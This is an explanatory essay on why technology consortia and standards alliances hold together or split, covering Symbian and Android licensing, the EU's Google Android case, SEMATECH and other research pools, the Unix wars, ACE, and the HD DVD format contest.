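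Opening the code was also slow, and fourteen months after the announcement only 12% of it was public. Mark Wilcox, a developer who wrote an account of Nokia's software troubles, thinks the legal checks took each engineer a couple of weeks at most, but The Register counts two years of work, by the end of which nobody wanted a licence. The Foundation's rules also barred it from any commercial activity. Mace reports that licensees were begging to pay for technical support, which the Foundation couldn't sell them. In *June 24th*, Wood (2018) looked back at the presentations from 1998 and 2008 and found the same mixture of vision and "naively audacious optimism" in both.

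Governance seems the better explanation for the exits up to 2004 and for the state Symbian was in when the iPhone arrived. It explains the 2010 departures less well, because by then Samsung and Sony Ericsson could get a more modern system from Google for free, and even a well-run consortium would have found it hard to keep them.

### Why phone makers stayed with Android

Google bought the start-up Android in 2005 and in November 2007 announced the Open Handset Alliance, a group of 34 companies that promised to support its operating system. Samsung, LG, Motorola, DoCoMo and Texas Instruments were among them, and the following year they also signed up for the Symbian Foundation. They were hedging, which cost them little because neither body required the kind of capital that Symbian's owners had put in.

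Google decided what went into each Android release. Members of the Open Handset Alliance didn't fund the core system or elect a board, so the alliance was hardly a consortium in the way Symbian was. Phone makers complained that Google released new versions too quickly, and they kept asking for new features in older versions, much as Symbian's customers had. But they couldn't veto anything, so a quarrel between two of them didn't hold up the software.

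Google could also afford to charge nothing for Android because it earned its money from search advertising. It gave Android far more resources than Symbian had and didn't require it to make a profit. Mace imagines a manager choosing between the two systems in 2010. Android is the safer choice, even if the manager dislikes Google. Symbian needs heavy customisation, and hardly anyone is available to help with it, while Android comes with technical support, an application store and plenty of programmers who already know Java and Linux.

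Google also had the advantage of not being a major phone maker, so giving it licence fees or good ideas didn't strengthen a direct competitor. This mattered less than one might expect from Symbian's history. Google bought Motorola's phone business in 2012 and owned it for about two years, and Samsung, LG and the rest kept making Android phones throughout. They may have trusted Google to treat them fairly, and they may also have had no workable alternative to Android.

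### How Google made a fork expensive

Anyone may copy Android's published code and change it, so a fork costs little to start. It is much harder to sell one, because the published code doesn't include the Play Store, where people get their applications, or Google's other apps. Phone makers need a licence for those, and Google attached conditions to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) sets out three kinds of contract:

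- Under **distribution agreements**, a manufacturer that wanted the Play Store had to install Google's search app and its Chrome browser as well.
- Under **anti-fragmentation agreements**, a manufacturer could get the licences for the Play Store and Google Search only if it undertook not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google hadn't approved.
- Under **revenue share agreements**, manufacturers and network operators received part of Google's advertising income if they didn't install a competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

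The anti-fragmentation agreements did the most to prevent forks, because they covered everything a manufacturer sold. Suppose a firm sells 10 million phones a year and Google's apps add $8 to its profit on each. A partner offers it $12 a phone to put a forked system on 500,000 of them. If only the forked phones lost Google's apps, the firm would gain $4 on each, or $2 million. Under the agreement, it risks losing the apps on all its phones. If that happens, it earns $6 million from the partner but loses $80 million. With these numbers, forking pays only if the firm moves more than two-thirds of its phones to the fork at once.

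A manufacturer would normally try out a new system on one model in one country and expand if it sold, but the agreement ruled this out for anyone who wanted to keep Google's apps on their other phones. Symbian placed no such restriction on Motorola, which could work on Linux and Microsoft phones, sell its Symbian shares and keep its licence on the same terms.

In September 2012, Acer, a Taiwanese member of the Open Handset Alliance, was about to launch a phone in China that ran Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Acer cancelled the launch event at the last moment. Alibaba said Google had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer on Android if the launch went ahead.

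Andy Rubin, who ran Android at Google, replied publicly that Aliyun used Android's runtime, framework and tools but was not compatible with it. He argued that Alliance members had promised to build one compatible Android, and that Alibaba could do as it liked but shouldn't expect help from a community whose rules it ignored. Alibaba answered that Aliyun was a separate system based on Linux, so it didn't need to be compatible.

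Google and Alibaba disagreed about what counts as a fork. If Alibaba was right, Acer was merely selling phones with two operating systems, as Samsung had done for years, but if Rubin was right, Acer was breaking a promise. Acer had to act before that was settled, because it sold Android phones in many countries and a single model for China was not worth putting those sales at risk. No court or neutral committee had to decide the question, because Google controlled the licences and Acer gave way within hours.

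### The European case

The European Commission decided in July 2018 that Google had abused its dominant position, and fined the company about €4.34 billion. The Commission treated all three kinds of contract as parts of one strategy to protect Google's position in search. It also found that the anti-fragmentation agreements had kept large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork of Android. Most of the manufacturers Amazon might have worked with had Google licences that they could lose.

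Google appealed, and in September 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld most of the decision. It struck out the part about revenue share agreements that covered a whole range of devices, and it reduced the fine by about 5%, to €4.125 billion. Google and its parent company Alphabet appealed again, but the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026, so the reduced fine stands.

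Google argued that the anti-fragmentation agreements were justified. This defence has some merit, given how three interfaces had fragmented Symbian. The General Court rejected Google's justifications, and the Court of Justice held that the General Court was entitled to do so. The Court of Justice agreed that the agreements were liable to shrink the market for incompatible versions of Android and so strengthen Google's dominance. It also held that the Commission didn't need to work out what would have happened without the agreements, because the evidence of harm to competition was sufficient.

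A partial test of that question came in October 2018, when Google changed its terms in Europe after the Commission's decision. A manufacturer could now sell forked phones there and still license Google's apps for its other models. The large Android manufacturers did not rush to build forks. A phone without the Play Store was hard to sell in Europe whatever the contract allowed, and by 2018 developers had been writing Android applications for ten years. The agreements may have mattered much more in 2012, when Alibaba and Amazon were still looking for manufacturers and a fork had fewer applications to match.

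## Why did some research pools survive losing members?

Symbian's owners argued over a product that each of them sold. Members of a research pool should have less to argue about, because their shared work stops before anything reaches a customer, but three well-known pools in computing and chip making had very different outcomes. Japan's VLSI project ran from 1976 to 1980 and finished its work without losing a member. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American pool dating from 1983, was in serious decline within about ten years. SEMATECH, which American chip makers set up in 1987, lost three of its 14 members by early 1993 but continued for more than twenty years afterward.

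| | VLSI project | MCC | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC, Toshiba | Most large US computer and chip companies except IBM | 14 US firms, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments |
| Budget | About ¥70 billion over four years | About $55–60 million a year | About $200 million a year |
| Public share | About 40% | Little at first, growing by 1994 | Just under half until 1996 |
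| Staff | About 100 people in a joint laboratory, others in company laboratories | Mostly its own hires | 497 of its own hires and 219 people on loan from members (1991) |
| Choice of projects | One programme, which the firms and the trade ministry agreed | Each member chose which programmes to fund | A board on which each member had one vote |
| Results | The association held the joint laboratory's patents | MCC owned them, and the members that had funded the programme had first use | Members had exclusive use at first, later only earlier access |

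The VLSI project figures are the rounded ones that histories usually give. *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (National Academies, 1992) puts MCC's budget at about $55 million a year, while *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (Werner, 1994) puts its private support above $60 million at its late-1980s peak. SEMATECH's staff numbers come from *Federal Research* (1992), a July briefing by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

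### Japan's fixed-term project

VLSI stands for very large-scale integration, the packing of many thousands of transistors onto one chip. Japan's trade ministry wanted the country's computer makers to catch up with IBM, so it brought together five firms that competed in both chips and computers. The joint laboratory spent only a small part of the project's money. It worked on tools and materials that all five would need, such as silicon crystals and machines that draw circuit patterns with electron beams. The firms did the rest of the work in their own groups' laboratories, and each designed its own chips.

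The firms had little reason to leave a project that would end in four years anyway. They also depended on the ministry for other things, which gave it leverage to keep the project together.

But a known end date may lead members to hold back results until the pool closes. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara found signs of this in Japanese consortia that started between 1980 and 1992. Participants' lead in patenting over similar firms levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew again. Before 1990, patents from the joint research often went to the consortium, so a firm that waited could keep the patent for itself. Alternatively, firms may have needed those years to develop what they had learned.

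People in both Japan and the United States believed that the VLSI project had greatly helped Japanese chip makers. According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, this belief helped inspire SEMATECH's cooperative structure.

### What went wrong at MCC

William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, led the creation of MCC in response to Japanese competition, according to Tech Monitor's *America’s flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots*. Gibson and Rogers studied MCC's troubles in the IC2 Institute's 1994 book *R&D Collaboration on Trial*.

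MCC had trouble with staffing. It hoped to borrow many of its researchers from its members, but they kept their best people at home. Admiral Bobby Inman, its first chief executive, turned down many of the candidates they offered and hired outsiders instead. This protected the quality of the research but made the results harder to pass on, because the outsiders had no member company to take them back to. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that executives at SEMATECH's member firms later said technology had spread most easily through direct contact between people.

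Members could also choose which of MCC's programmes to fund, so a firm might pay for research on chip packaging but not on software. This attracted firms with different interests, but it left each programme with only a few sponsors. Suppose a programme costs $12 million a year and six members share it equally. If two leave, the other four must each pay $3 million instead of $2 million, a 50% increase. If a pool of 14 with a single budget loses two members, the others' shares rise by only a sixth. MCC also had to withhold each programme's results from members that hadn't paid for it, which defeated some of the purpose of working together.

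Even the sponsors struggled to use the research they had paid for. Much of it was aimed many years ahead, while their product divisions wanted help with the next product. MCC's prototypes needed a lot more work before anyone could sell them, and the engineers who would have to do that work had often played no part in the research. MCC took the problem seriously enough to have a director of technology transfer for its programme on chip-design software, a post Werner held for six years.

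Werner reports that by 1994 MCC's private support had fallen to less than half its peak, while its government funding had steadily risen. Its chief executive, Craig Fields, resigned unexpectedly that March. Texas Monthly described MCC as near its end after little more than a decade. Government contracts kept it open for a while but shifted it from pooling research among rivals toward contract work. MCC's board voted to close it in 2000.

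### SEMATECH turns to its suppliers

SEMATECH's founders planned to develop better chipmaking methods in their own plant. The plan was to produce chips with 0.35-micron features there by 1993, six to twelve months ahead of the leading foreign firms (Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, 1989). The founders expected to spend more than 80% of the budget inside the consortium (GAO, *Federal Research*, September 1992).

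Sharing manufacturing processes was awkward for rival chip makers. A company's process, the steps and machine settings it uses to turn silicon into working chips, is one of its main advantages over competitors. Members learned something when they talked, and often found that they had been guarding the same secrets, but each still had a reason to keep its best methods to itself.

The nine largest makers of chip equipment were all American in 1980, but by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. In 1989 an internal SEMATECH study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced plants from American suppliers. SEMATECH concluded that those suppliers might not survive. It therefore gave priority to strengthening them and cut back its work on manufacturing methods. GAO calculated that outside research, mostly contracts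 with suppliers, took about 48% of the 1991 budget. The Los Angeles Times put spending on all equipment programmes at more than 60%.

Equipment is easier for rivals to share because they all buy it and none of them sells it. A more reliable machine helps every member, and no member has to reveal what it plans to make with the machine. The members could also agree on what to ask for. Silicon Valley Group, a supplier, was developing 28 subsystems for one machine at once to satisfy requests from several chip makers. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems, and the first ten became the standard version, which cut nine months from the development time.

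The drawback was that firms outside the pool could buy the machines too. At first, SEMATECH required suppliers to sell equipment from its projects only to members for a year. But suppliers needed customers all over the world, so in 1991 SEMATECH replaced the ban with a right for members to order and receive new machines first. Irwin and Klenow put this advantage at six to nine months. Rockwell, a member, saw a paradox in American chip makers needing competitive American suppliers to catch up, when those suppliers had to sell to Japanese chip makers too in order to be competitive.

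The membership rules dealt with free riding more crudely. A company that joined late had to pay dues for every year since the start, so it couldn't avoid them by waiting to see whether SEMATECH worked. The back dues also made joining late very expensive. In 1992 the board agreed in principle to drop the rule, but no serious applicant had yet come forward.

### Three members leave

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they would leave SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. Harris and LSI Logic told GAO that they hadn't received the returns they expected. They had wanted help raising yields, the share of chips that work, and cutting costs through better manufacturing methods, and were less interested in next-generation equipment. Micron didn't answer GAO's questions, but Irwin and Klenow report that all three firms complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing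 processes and was handing cash to equipment companies.

These three members had a reasonable case, since the change that made SEMATECH more useful to most members meant it was no longer doing what the three had joined it to do.

The dues may have made this worse for small firms. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, but never less than $1 million or more than $15 million. A firm with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Executives at small companies that had not joined told GAO that they couldn't afford the minimum.

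Most of the other members were satisfied. Six firms, including IBM and Motorola, told GAO that they were at least breaking even, and AT&T and Texas Instruments had reached that point in 1991. NCR said new technology had entered its manufacturing 9 to 12 months sooner. But the benefits were uneven. Flamm and Wang describe a dissertation in which John Horrigan studied how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained a good deal, while firms that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, gained little.

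In the mobile phone alliances that Gerges-Yammine and Ter Wal studied, firms copied rivals that left, partly because they couldn't judge the technology themselves. SEMATECH's members had less need to guess, because some used its machines on their own production lines and could measure the results. They therefore learned little when a member left over the choice of projects.

The government's money also made it easier for SEMATECH to survive losing members. In the five-member pool from the discussion of exit, each firm pays 4, receives 1.5 for every member and could earn 3 elsewhere, so staying is worthwhile only if all five stay. If a government matches every fee and the extra money does as much good as the fees, each firm receives 3 for every member, and the pool needs only three members.

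A member also had to give two years' notice, which gave the others time to adjust. And the largest members stayed, which probably mattered most. When Congress was considering how long to keep funding SEMATECH, the consortium's officials suggested ending the funding if one of the largest members left because it was no longer getting enough out of the pool.

### After the subsidy

In 1992 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, proposed to cut its contribution to SEMATECH from $100 million to $80 million, and then to make the consortium compete with other organisations for money. GAO asked the 12 remaining members whether they would make up the $20 million, and ten said or implied that they wouldn't. But federal funding ended in 1996 by mutual agreement, and the members then paid more than they had before, according to Flamm and Wang. Their answers to GAO may have understated what they would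 pay, since firms that hope to keep a subsidy have good reason to do so.

SEMATECH also found new members abroad. It had begun as a defence against foreign competition, and in 1988 it rejected a Japanese applicant (NEC according to Flamm and Wang, Hitachi's American subsidiary according to Irwin and Klenow). In 1995 it started working with foreign firms on equipment for larger silicon wafers. Semiconductor Digest reported that Hyundai, Philips, SGS-Thomson, Siemens and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC agreed in 1998 to join a new body, International SEMATECH. Samsung and LG declined, and Japanese companies were not invited. The original consortium merged into the new one in 1999. A few years later its 13 corporate members, five of them foreign, accounted for a larger share of world chip sales than the founders had in 1987.

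Members still used the threat of leaving to influence the research. Sloley reported that Motorola, by then paying $20 million a year, gave its two years' notice in 1998 and said it would leave unless SEMATECH's priorities moved closer to its own. Micron came back in 2007, but only to a programme on cutting manufacturing costs. Its spokesperson called the programme's goals "better aligned for our business needs", according to Semiconductor Digest (2007). LSI Logic and Harris had wanted something similar in 1992. SEMATECH later moved to Albany, New York, where a state university institute absorbed what was left of it in 2015. It had lasted 28 years, but was an all-American pool for less than half of that time.

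### Did members do less research, or less duplicate research?

Irwin and Klenow estimated SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending, using data on 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 members. They controlled for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age and anything that affected the whole industry in a given year. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. Taking 1.4 points as a typical figure, they estimated that members together spent about $300 million a year less than they would have otherwise, equal to about 9% of the industry's research spending.

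Irwin and Klenow considered two ways SEMATECH might have changed its members' research spending. It might have committed firms to useful research that each would rather have left to the others, which could have raised members' spending by up to $100 million a year. Or it might have saved them from doing the same work separately, which should have lowered spending. They concluded that the evidence favoured the second explanation.

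But spending can also fall because firms are trying less hard. Suppose three firms each spend $10 million testing the same machine. If they run one test together, they spend $10 million instead of $30 million and learn just as much. If they had instead planned to test three different machines, and two of them cancel in the hope of using the third firm's results, spending again falls by $20 million, but the industry learns about one machine instead of three. SEMATECH's compulsory dues kept members from paying nothing, but a member could still cut useful work at home. Spending could also have fallen without any free riding. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's spillover model, firms that plan their research together do less of it than firms that plan separately if little of it reaches their rivals.

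Firms that avoid duplicate work should earn more. Members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other firms, which fits the explanation Irwin and Klenow prefer. But a firm that skimps on research can also look more profitable for a while. Productivity estimates might have settled the question, but Irwin and Klenow's were too imprecise.

Flamm and Wang re-ran the analysis behind the spending estimate on the original data and found serious reporting errors. One published estimate, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about 0.01. A version that gave more weight to larger firms still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Adding 46 firms and five more years of data didn't make the results much more stable. They think membership probably reduced research spending somewhat,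 but that this doesn't show what kind of research SEMATECH did or whether it deserved a subsidy. Members kept paying after the subsidy ended, which is better evidence of SEMATECH's value.

### What made Japanese consortia work better?

Branstetter and Sakakibara had data on results as well as spending. For about 145 government-supported Japanese consortia, they counted patents in the technologies each consortium targeted and compared participants with similar firms that hadn't joined. In their strictest comparison, participation raised patenting in the United States by about 5%. They used American patents as a measure of quality because a Japanese firm would go to the trouble of applying there only for its more promising ideas.

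Patenting rose more when a consortium's members worked on similar technologies and when the research was more basic. It seemed to rise less when members sold competing products. In one set of estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in technological similarity went with roughly 14% more patents, and the same increase in product overlap went with roughly 8% fewer. The technology finding held up in stricter tests, but the product finding did not. Budget size made surprisingly little difference. Either a consortium's design matters more than its budget, or the figures for research spending were too rough to show the effect.

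*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara 1997), an earlier study by the same pair, found that firms that took part often spent more on research, the opposite of the SEMATECH estimate. Differences in membership may explain this. Since the early 1980s the Japanese government had tried to bring together firms with complementary skills. In a model by Sakakibara, firms in a consortium that spans several industries do more research of their own because they have more to learn from one another. SEMATECH's members were mostly large chip makers with similar manufacturing problems, so they had more duplicate work to cut.

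SEMATECH's turn to equipment only partly fits the findings on Japanese consortia. It moved the shared research away from what members competed over, but developing a machine for the next generation of factories is applied work, and the Japanese consortia did better with basic research.

### Did SEMATECH revive the American chip industry?

American chip makers did recover. Between 1986 and 1991, the share of their chips that passed the last electrical test on the wafer rose from 60% to 84%, while Japan's rose from 75% to 93%, according to industry figures in GAO's briefing. American firms' share of the world market also rose, from 34.9% in 1990 to 36.5% in 1991. SEMATECH helped keep American suppliers in business. Motorola had expected to buy most of the equipment for one new plant from foreign firms, but bought almost 80% of it from American ones.

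The help to suppliers didn't always last. Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon, was SEMATECH's largest project and cost $145 million between 1988 and 1992. Most of that work involved two suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. GCA's owner closed it in 1993, though members had praised its new machines a year earlier.

The timing also suggests that SEMATECH was not the main cause of the recovery. The industry's profits began to improve in 1988, when SEMATECH was still building its plant and had not yet turned to equipment. Irwin and Klenow think other changes at about the same time may explain most of the turnaround. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement with Japan had reduced foreign competition, and the market was shifting from memory chips to microprocessors.

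## Why did computer and disc makers split into rival camps?

SEMATECH's members could share work on equipment that none of them sold, but computer makers found it harder to share an operating system. In the late 1980s most of them said they wanted a single version of Unix, so that a program written for one company's machine would run on any other's, but they ended up with two organisations, each promoting a different version.

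### How Unix split

According to *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* (Saloner, 1988), a paper that one of the two camps partly funded, AT&T practically gave away Unix, which came from its Bell Labs, while regulation kept it out of the computer business. Computer makers and the University of California, Berkeley, developed their own versions. By the end of 1987, there were 600,000 Unix installations, 256,000 of them less than a year old. AT&T was by then free to compete with the companies that used its system.

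AT&T then took a stake in Sun Microsystems, which made workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists. The two agreed to combine AT&T's Unix with parts of the Berkeley version that Sun used. This would have closed the widest gap between Unix versions, but it alarmed rivals. Salus (2015), in *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars*, recalls that AT&T promised Sun preferential treatment as AT&T developed new software, and that other vendors expected Sun to get a head start. AT&T was also tightening its licensing terms for the code.

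On 7 January 1988 about a dozen companies met at an office of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in Palo Alto. They asked AT&T for a meeting, got one three weeks later, and gained nothing from it. In March they decided to invite IBM. On 17 May seven companies, including IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard (HP), announced the Open Software Foundation, which would build a common system starting from IBM's version of Unix. Each sponsor pledged $4.5 million a year for three years and received a seat on the board. AT&T declined an invitation to join, according to *UNIX vs. UNIX*. The two sides discussed merging their efforts, but in October Sun, Fujitsu, Unisys and others formed a group around AT&T, and this group became Unix International.

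### Why a merger was so hard

Saloner thought AT&T could probably have ensured the Foundation's success by joining it. But if AT&T's own version won, every computer maker would need a licence from AT&T, and AT&T could charge more as customers used that version more widely.

IBM and DEC earned much of their money from customers who couldn't easily leave. Suppose a company has written all its software for DEC machines and needs an upgrade that would cost $150,000 in an open market. If switching to another maker would cost it another $100,000, DEC can charge nearly $250,000. A common Unix would remove most of that extra profit, so DEC would prefer that it came late or not at all.

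But DEC couldn't stay out, because some customers were already insisting on a standard. The US government ruled, over DEC's objections, that the Air Force could specify a standard software system in a $3.5 billion contract. Once open systems looked likely to spread anyway, large vendors were better off taking part. A divided movement still suited them better than a united one, so they had reason to demand terms that AT&T might refuse. The customers, who stood to gain most from a merger, had no part in the negotiations.

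Simcoe and Watson observe that coordination on any particular standard often has opponents. IBM and DEC are imperfect examples of such opponents, because they were also paying for a standard.

Saloner also noticed that competition from AT&T helped hold the Foundation together. The Foundation's staff chose among technologies that companies submitted, without waiting for everyone to agree. This was faster than a consensus committee, but a sponsor that lost several decisions might go back to promoting its own system. As long as AT&T's camp was strong, doing so risked handing AT&T the market for open systems.

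### Predicting the two camps

In 1995 Robert Axelrod, Will Mitchell, Robert Thomas, Scott Bennett and Erhard Bruderer tried to explain which firm joined which Unix camp. In their model, a firm likes a large alliance because its standard will reach a bigger market, but it dislikes sharing that standard with rivals, especially close ones. The benefit *U* that a firm gets from an alliance is:

*U* = *S* − [α*D* + (α + β)*C*]

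*S* is the combined size of the other firms in the alliance, *D* that of the distant rivals among them, and *C* that of the close rivals. The parameter α measures how much any rival's presence hurts, and β how much more it hurts if the rival is close.

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 1. Each unit of a distant rival's size adds 0.5 to the firm's benefit from joining an alliance, and each unit of a close rival's size subtracts 0.5. An alliance with 40 units of distant rivals and 20 of close ones is worth 10 to the firm. A second alliance, with 25 units of distant rivals and no close ones, is worth 12.5, so the firm joins the second even though the first is more than twice as large.

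The study covered nine companies. It measured each firm's size by its share of the technical workstation market, except for AT&T, whose size was an expert estimate. It classed two firms as close rivals or not based on how far each specialised in Unix workstations. The researchers then looked for stable groupings, in which no firm would gain by switching sides. To find them, they added up all the firms' benefits, weighted by size, and looked for arrangements where no single switch would raise the total. This works because attraction between two firms is mutual in this model, so a switch raises the total exactly when it benefits the firm making it. Nine firms can form at most two camps in only 256 ways, including one with all of them together.

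With α and β both set to 1, two groupings were stable and scored equally well. One of them was close to the real split.

| | Camp with Sun | Other camp | Firms misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | AT&T, Prime, Sun | Apollo, DEC, HP, IBM, Intergraph, Silicon Graphics | |
| Closer prediction | AT&T, IBM, Prime, Sun | Apollo, DEC, HP, Intergraph, Silicon Graphics | IBM |
| Other prediction | DEC, HP, Sun | Apollo, AT&T, IBM, Intergraph, Prime, Silicon Graphics | AT&T, DEC, HP, Prime |

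Placing eight of nine firms correctly is less impressive than it sounds, because the model produced two predictions. If all 256 arrangements were equally likely, one random guess would do at least that well ten times in 256, or about 4% of the time, and a second guess would roughly double the odds. The model's other prediction placed five firms correctly, which is the lowest score possible because it doesn't matter which predicted camp is matched with which real one. The two predictions differ only in whether Sun is grouped with AT&T, IBM and Prime or with DEC and HP, so the model left open whether AT&T would end up with Sun, its business partner.

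A much simpler prediction, that AT&T and Sun would side against all the other companies, does equally well and is wrong only about Prime. Anyone who had read the news in early 1988 could have made it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prediction uses information that wasn't in the model, but it suggests that a score of eight was not hard to reach.

The limit of two camps is a bigger problem. With α and β at 1, a distant rival adds nothing to an alliance and a close rival makes it worse, so no firm gains by joining another. Florian and Galam (2000), in *Optimizing Conflicts in the Formation of Strategic Alliances*, reran the Unix case without the limit and found 150 stable groupings, with an average of 6.57 alliances in each. Axelrod and his colleagues had defended the limit by arguing that a standard loses its value as competing standards multiply. Florian and Galam reply that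 the formula already rewards size, so it should produce a small number of alliances without the limit.

They also tried lower values of α. If α and β add up to less than 1, all nine firms join a single alliance. Two camps can appear at somewhat higher values of β, but the most common pair was Sun, AT&T and IBM against the rest, which puts IBM and Prime in the wrong camps. The real split ranked ninth among the 14 types of two-camp result. Axelrod and Bennett had applied an earlier version of the model to the alliances of the Second World War, and it had the same weakness. It placed most of the 17 countries correctly when limited to two sides, but produced three sides without that limit.

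The idea that firms weigh the size of an alliance against the rivals in it is still plausible, and Saloner's account of the Unix companies supports it. But the nine firms don't provide much evidence for this formula, because their split is a single case and the researchers already knew its outcome.

### Microsoft and the truce of 1993

By the early 1990s each camp had about 200 members. A recession had pushed several of the largest vendors, including IBM and DEC, into losses, and Microsoft was preparing Windows NT, an operating system for the more powerful machines that ran Unix.

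On 17 March 1993 six suppliers, including IBM, HP, Sun and AT&T's Unix subsidiary, agreed on a common desktop and programming interfaces for it. Their press release, *Unix Leaders Announce Common Open Software Environment* (1993), attributed the move to customer demand. The Los Angeles Times article *Unix Suppliers Link Up to Fight Microsoft* (1993) described it as an effort to head off Microsoft and protect Unix sales of about $15 billion a year. One analyst told the paper that the companies had little hope even with the agreement, and would have had none without it.

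Sloley reports that HP and IBM, which had started the effort, first took a much broader plan to independent software companies and failed to win their support. The version that succeeded left each supplier with its own kernel, the core of the operating system. HP's Bernard Guidon told Tech Monitor, in *IBM-Hewlett alliance aims for Unified Unix*, that customers didn't care about the kernel. Microsoft's product manager for NT said that a shared kernel would have been a much more powerful statement. A shared kernel would also have required companies to give up more of what they had built.

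Like Symbian's founders, the Unix rivals came together against a common enemy. Their truce fits the alliance model in one respect. If losing to Microsoft mattered more than losing to one another, α and β would fall, and a single alliance would become more attractive. But the original quarrel had also faded. AT&T had sold its shares in Sun and was about to sell its Unix business to Novell, a software company that didn't make computers. Guidon said this sale had made agreement easier. Microsoft's arrival probably explains the timing, but the truce might have been much harder to reach if AT&T had still owned both Unix and part of Sun.

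Later in 1993 more than 75 companies backed a common Unix programming interface, according to Tech Monitor's *Over 75 companies come together to give Unified Unix their blessing*. In March 1994, after Unix International had disbanded, former members of both camps joined a reorganised Open Software Foundation, in which companies would fund individual projects. Salus thinks the real beneficiary of the fight was Linux, a free system that neither camp had built.

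### The Advanced Computing Environment

Some of the same companies joined a shorter-lived pool, the Advanced Computing Environment (ACE), which 21 companies announced in April 1991. Compaq, Microsoft, DEC, the chip designer MIPS and the software company Santa Cruz Operation led the group. The members wanted to repeat the success of the IBM personal computer with a standard machine based on a new MIPS processor, so that customers could buy compatible hardware from any of them.

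The members disagreed about software from the first day. ACE endorsed two competing operating systems: Santa Cruz's, which didn't yet run on MIPS chips, and Microsoft's, which didn't yet exist. A group of dissidents preferred AT&T's Unix, which also stored data in a different byte order. According to Tech Monitor's *The 21-strong ACE Consortium’s new hardware standard is overshadowed by politics*, the dissidents had signed agreements not to say so in public. To change sides, a company apparently had to wait 30 days after last receiving a draft specification or give five days' notice, whichever took longer.

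Compaq mattered most because it was the leading supplier of IBM-compatible computers, which gave ACE a foothold in the mass market. Compaq had nearly joined Sun's camp the previous autumn. Karron, summarising a press report at the time, wrote that companies in the MIPS camp had persuaded Compaq's executives that they would always be followers if they joined Sun.

Compaq's board removed the company's founder, Rod Canion, in 1991, and profit fell 60% to $45 million in the first quarter of 1992. Compaq withdrew from ACE on 27 April 1992. Its new managers were concentrating on cheap personal computers, and ACE would have required heavy development spending for small initial revenues (*Compaq, SCO Drop ACE Plans*, 1992). Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the withdrawal effectively killed the consortium (*Crosswinds Still Buffet Computer Industry in U.S*, 1992).

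Santa Cruz stopped its MIPS work almost immediately, mainly, it said, because Intel's next processor was expected to match the performance that ACE had promised. It also had hardly any buyers left in the pool for the version of Unix it was preparing, because DEC and most of the other remaining members had chosen other versions. DEC was also moving to its own Alpha chip. Sloley traces the two departures to a meeting the Friday before, where members decided to play down the Intel half of the plan.

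Compaq's departure therefore led other members to leave, but the consortium was already weak. If Intel was catching up, the MIPS machine had lost its main advantage whether or not Compaq stayed. Sloley reported that by the summer, 15 months after the launch, ACE had stopped holding meetings and the remaining members were getting their money back. ACE's hardware specification survived for a time as a way to run Windows NT on MIPS chips.

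### Warner and the end of HD DVD

The contest over high-definition video discs ended more abruptly. Sony and its partners backed Blu-ray, and Toshiba led the camp behind HD DVD. Both formats reached shops in 2006. Blu-ray discs held more, while HD DVDs were cheaper to make because manufacturers could adapt existing DVD equipment. Hollywood studios split between the two formats, and many customers put off buying either.

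Blu-ray had outsold HD DVD two to one since January 2007, helped by Disney, Fox and the 1.6 million PlayStation 3 consoles that could play its discs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A slow-motion fight scene in high definition*. On 20 August, Paramount, which had released films in both formats, and DreamWorks Animation, which had used neither, announced that they would support only HD DVD.

The Los Angeles Times and The New York Times both reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two studios received about $150 million for this. The Los Angeles Times's sources, people with knowledge of the terms, said Toshiba had paid it. The New York Times's sources were two executives at Viacom, Paramount's parent company. They described the money as a mixture of cash and promotional guarantees, according to TV Technology's *Two movie studios support HD-DVD format*. Toshiba declined to comment on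 any marketing payments and said the studios had chosen HD DVD on its merits. Microsoft, which also backed HD DVD, denied giving them any financial incentive.

Warner was the last major studio still releasing films in both formats. It had announced a disc with one format on each side, but shelved the idea in November 2007 after other studios showed little interest. On 4 January 2008 it chose Blu-ray and said it would stop releasing HD DVDs at the end of May. MovieWeb's *Warner Bros. to Release Its High-Definition DVD Titles Exclusively on Blu-ray* reports that Warner's chairman, Barry Meyer, warned that the opportunity for high-definition discs could pass if the confusion continued. Rumours spread that someone had paid Warner as well, but Audioholics' *Blu-ray snags Warner Bros exclusive* (2008) treated them only as rumours, and much less evidence supports them than supports the reports about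 Paramount.

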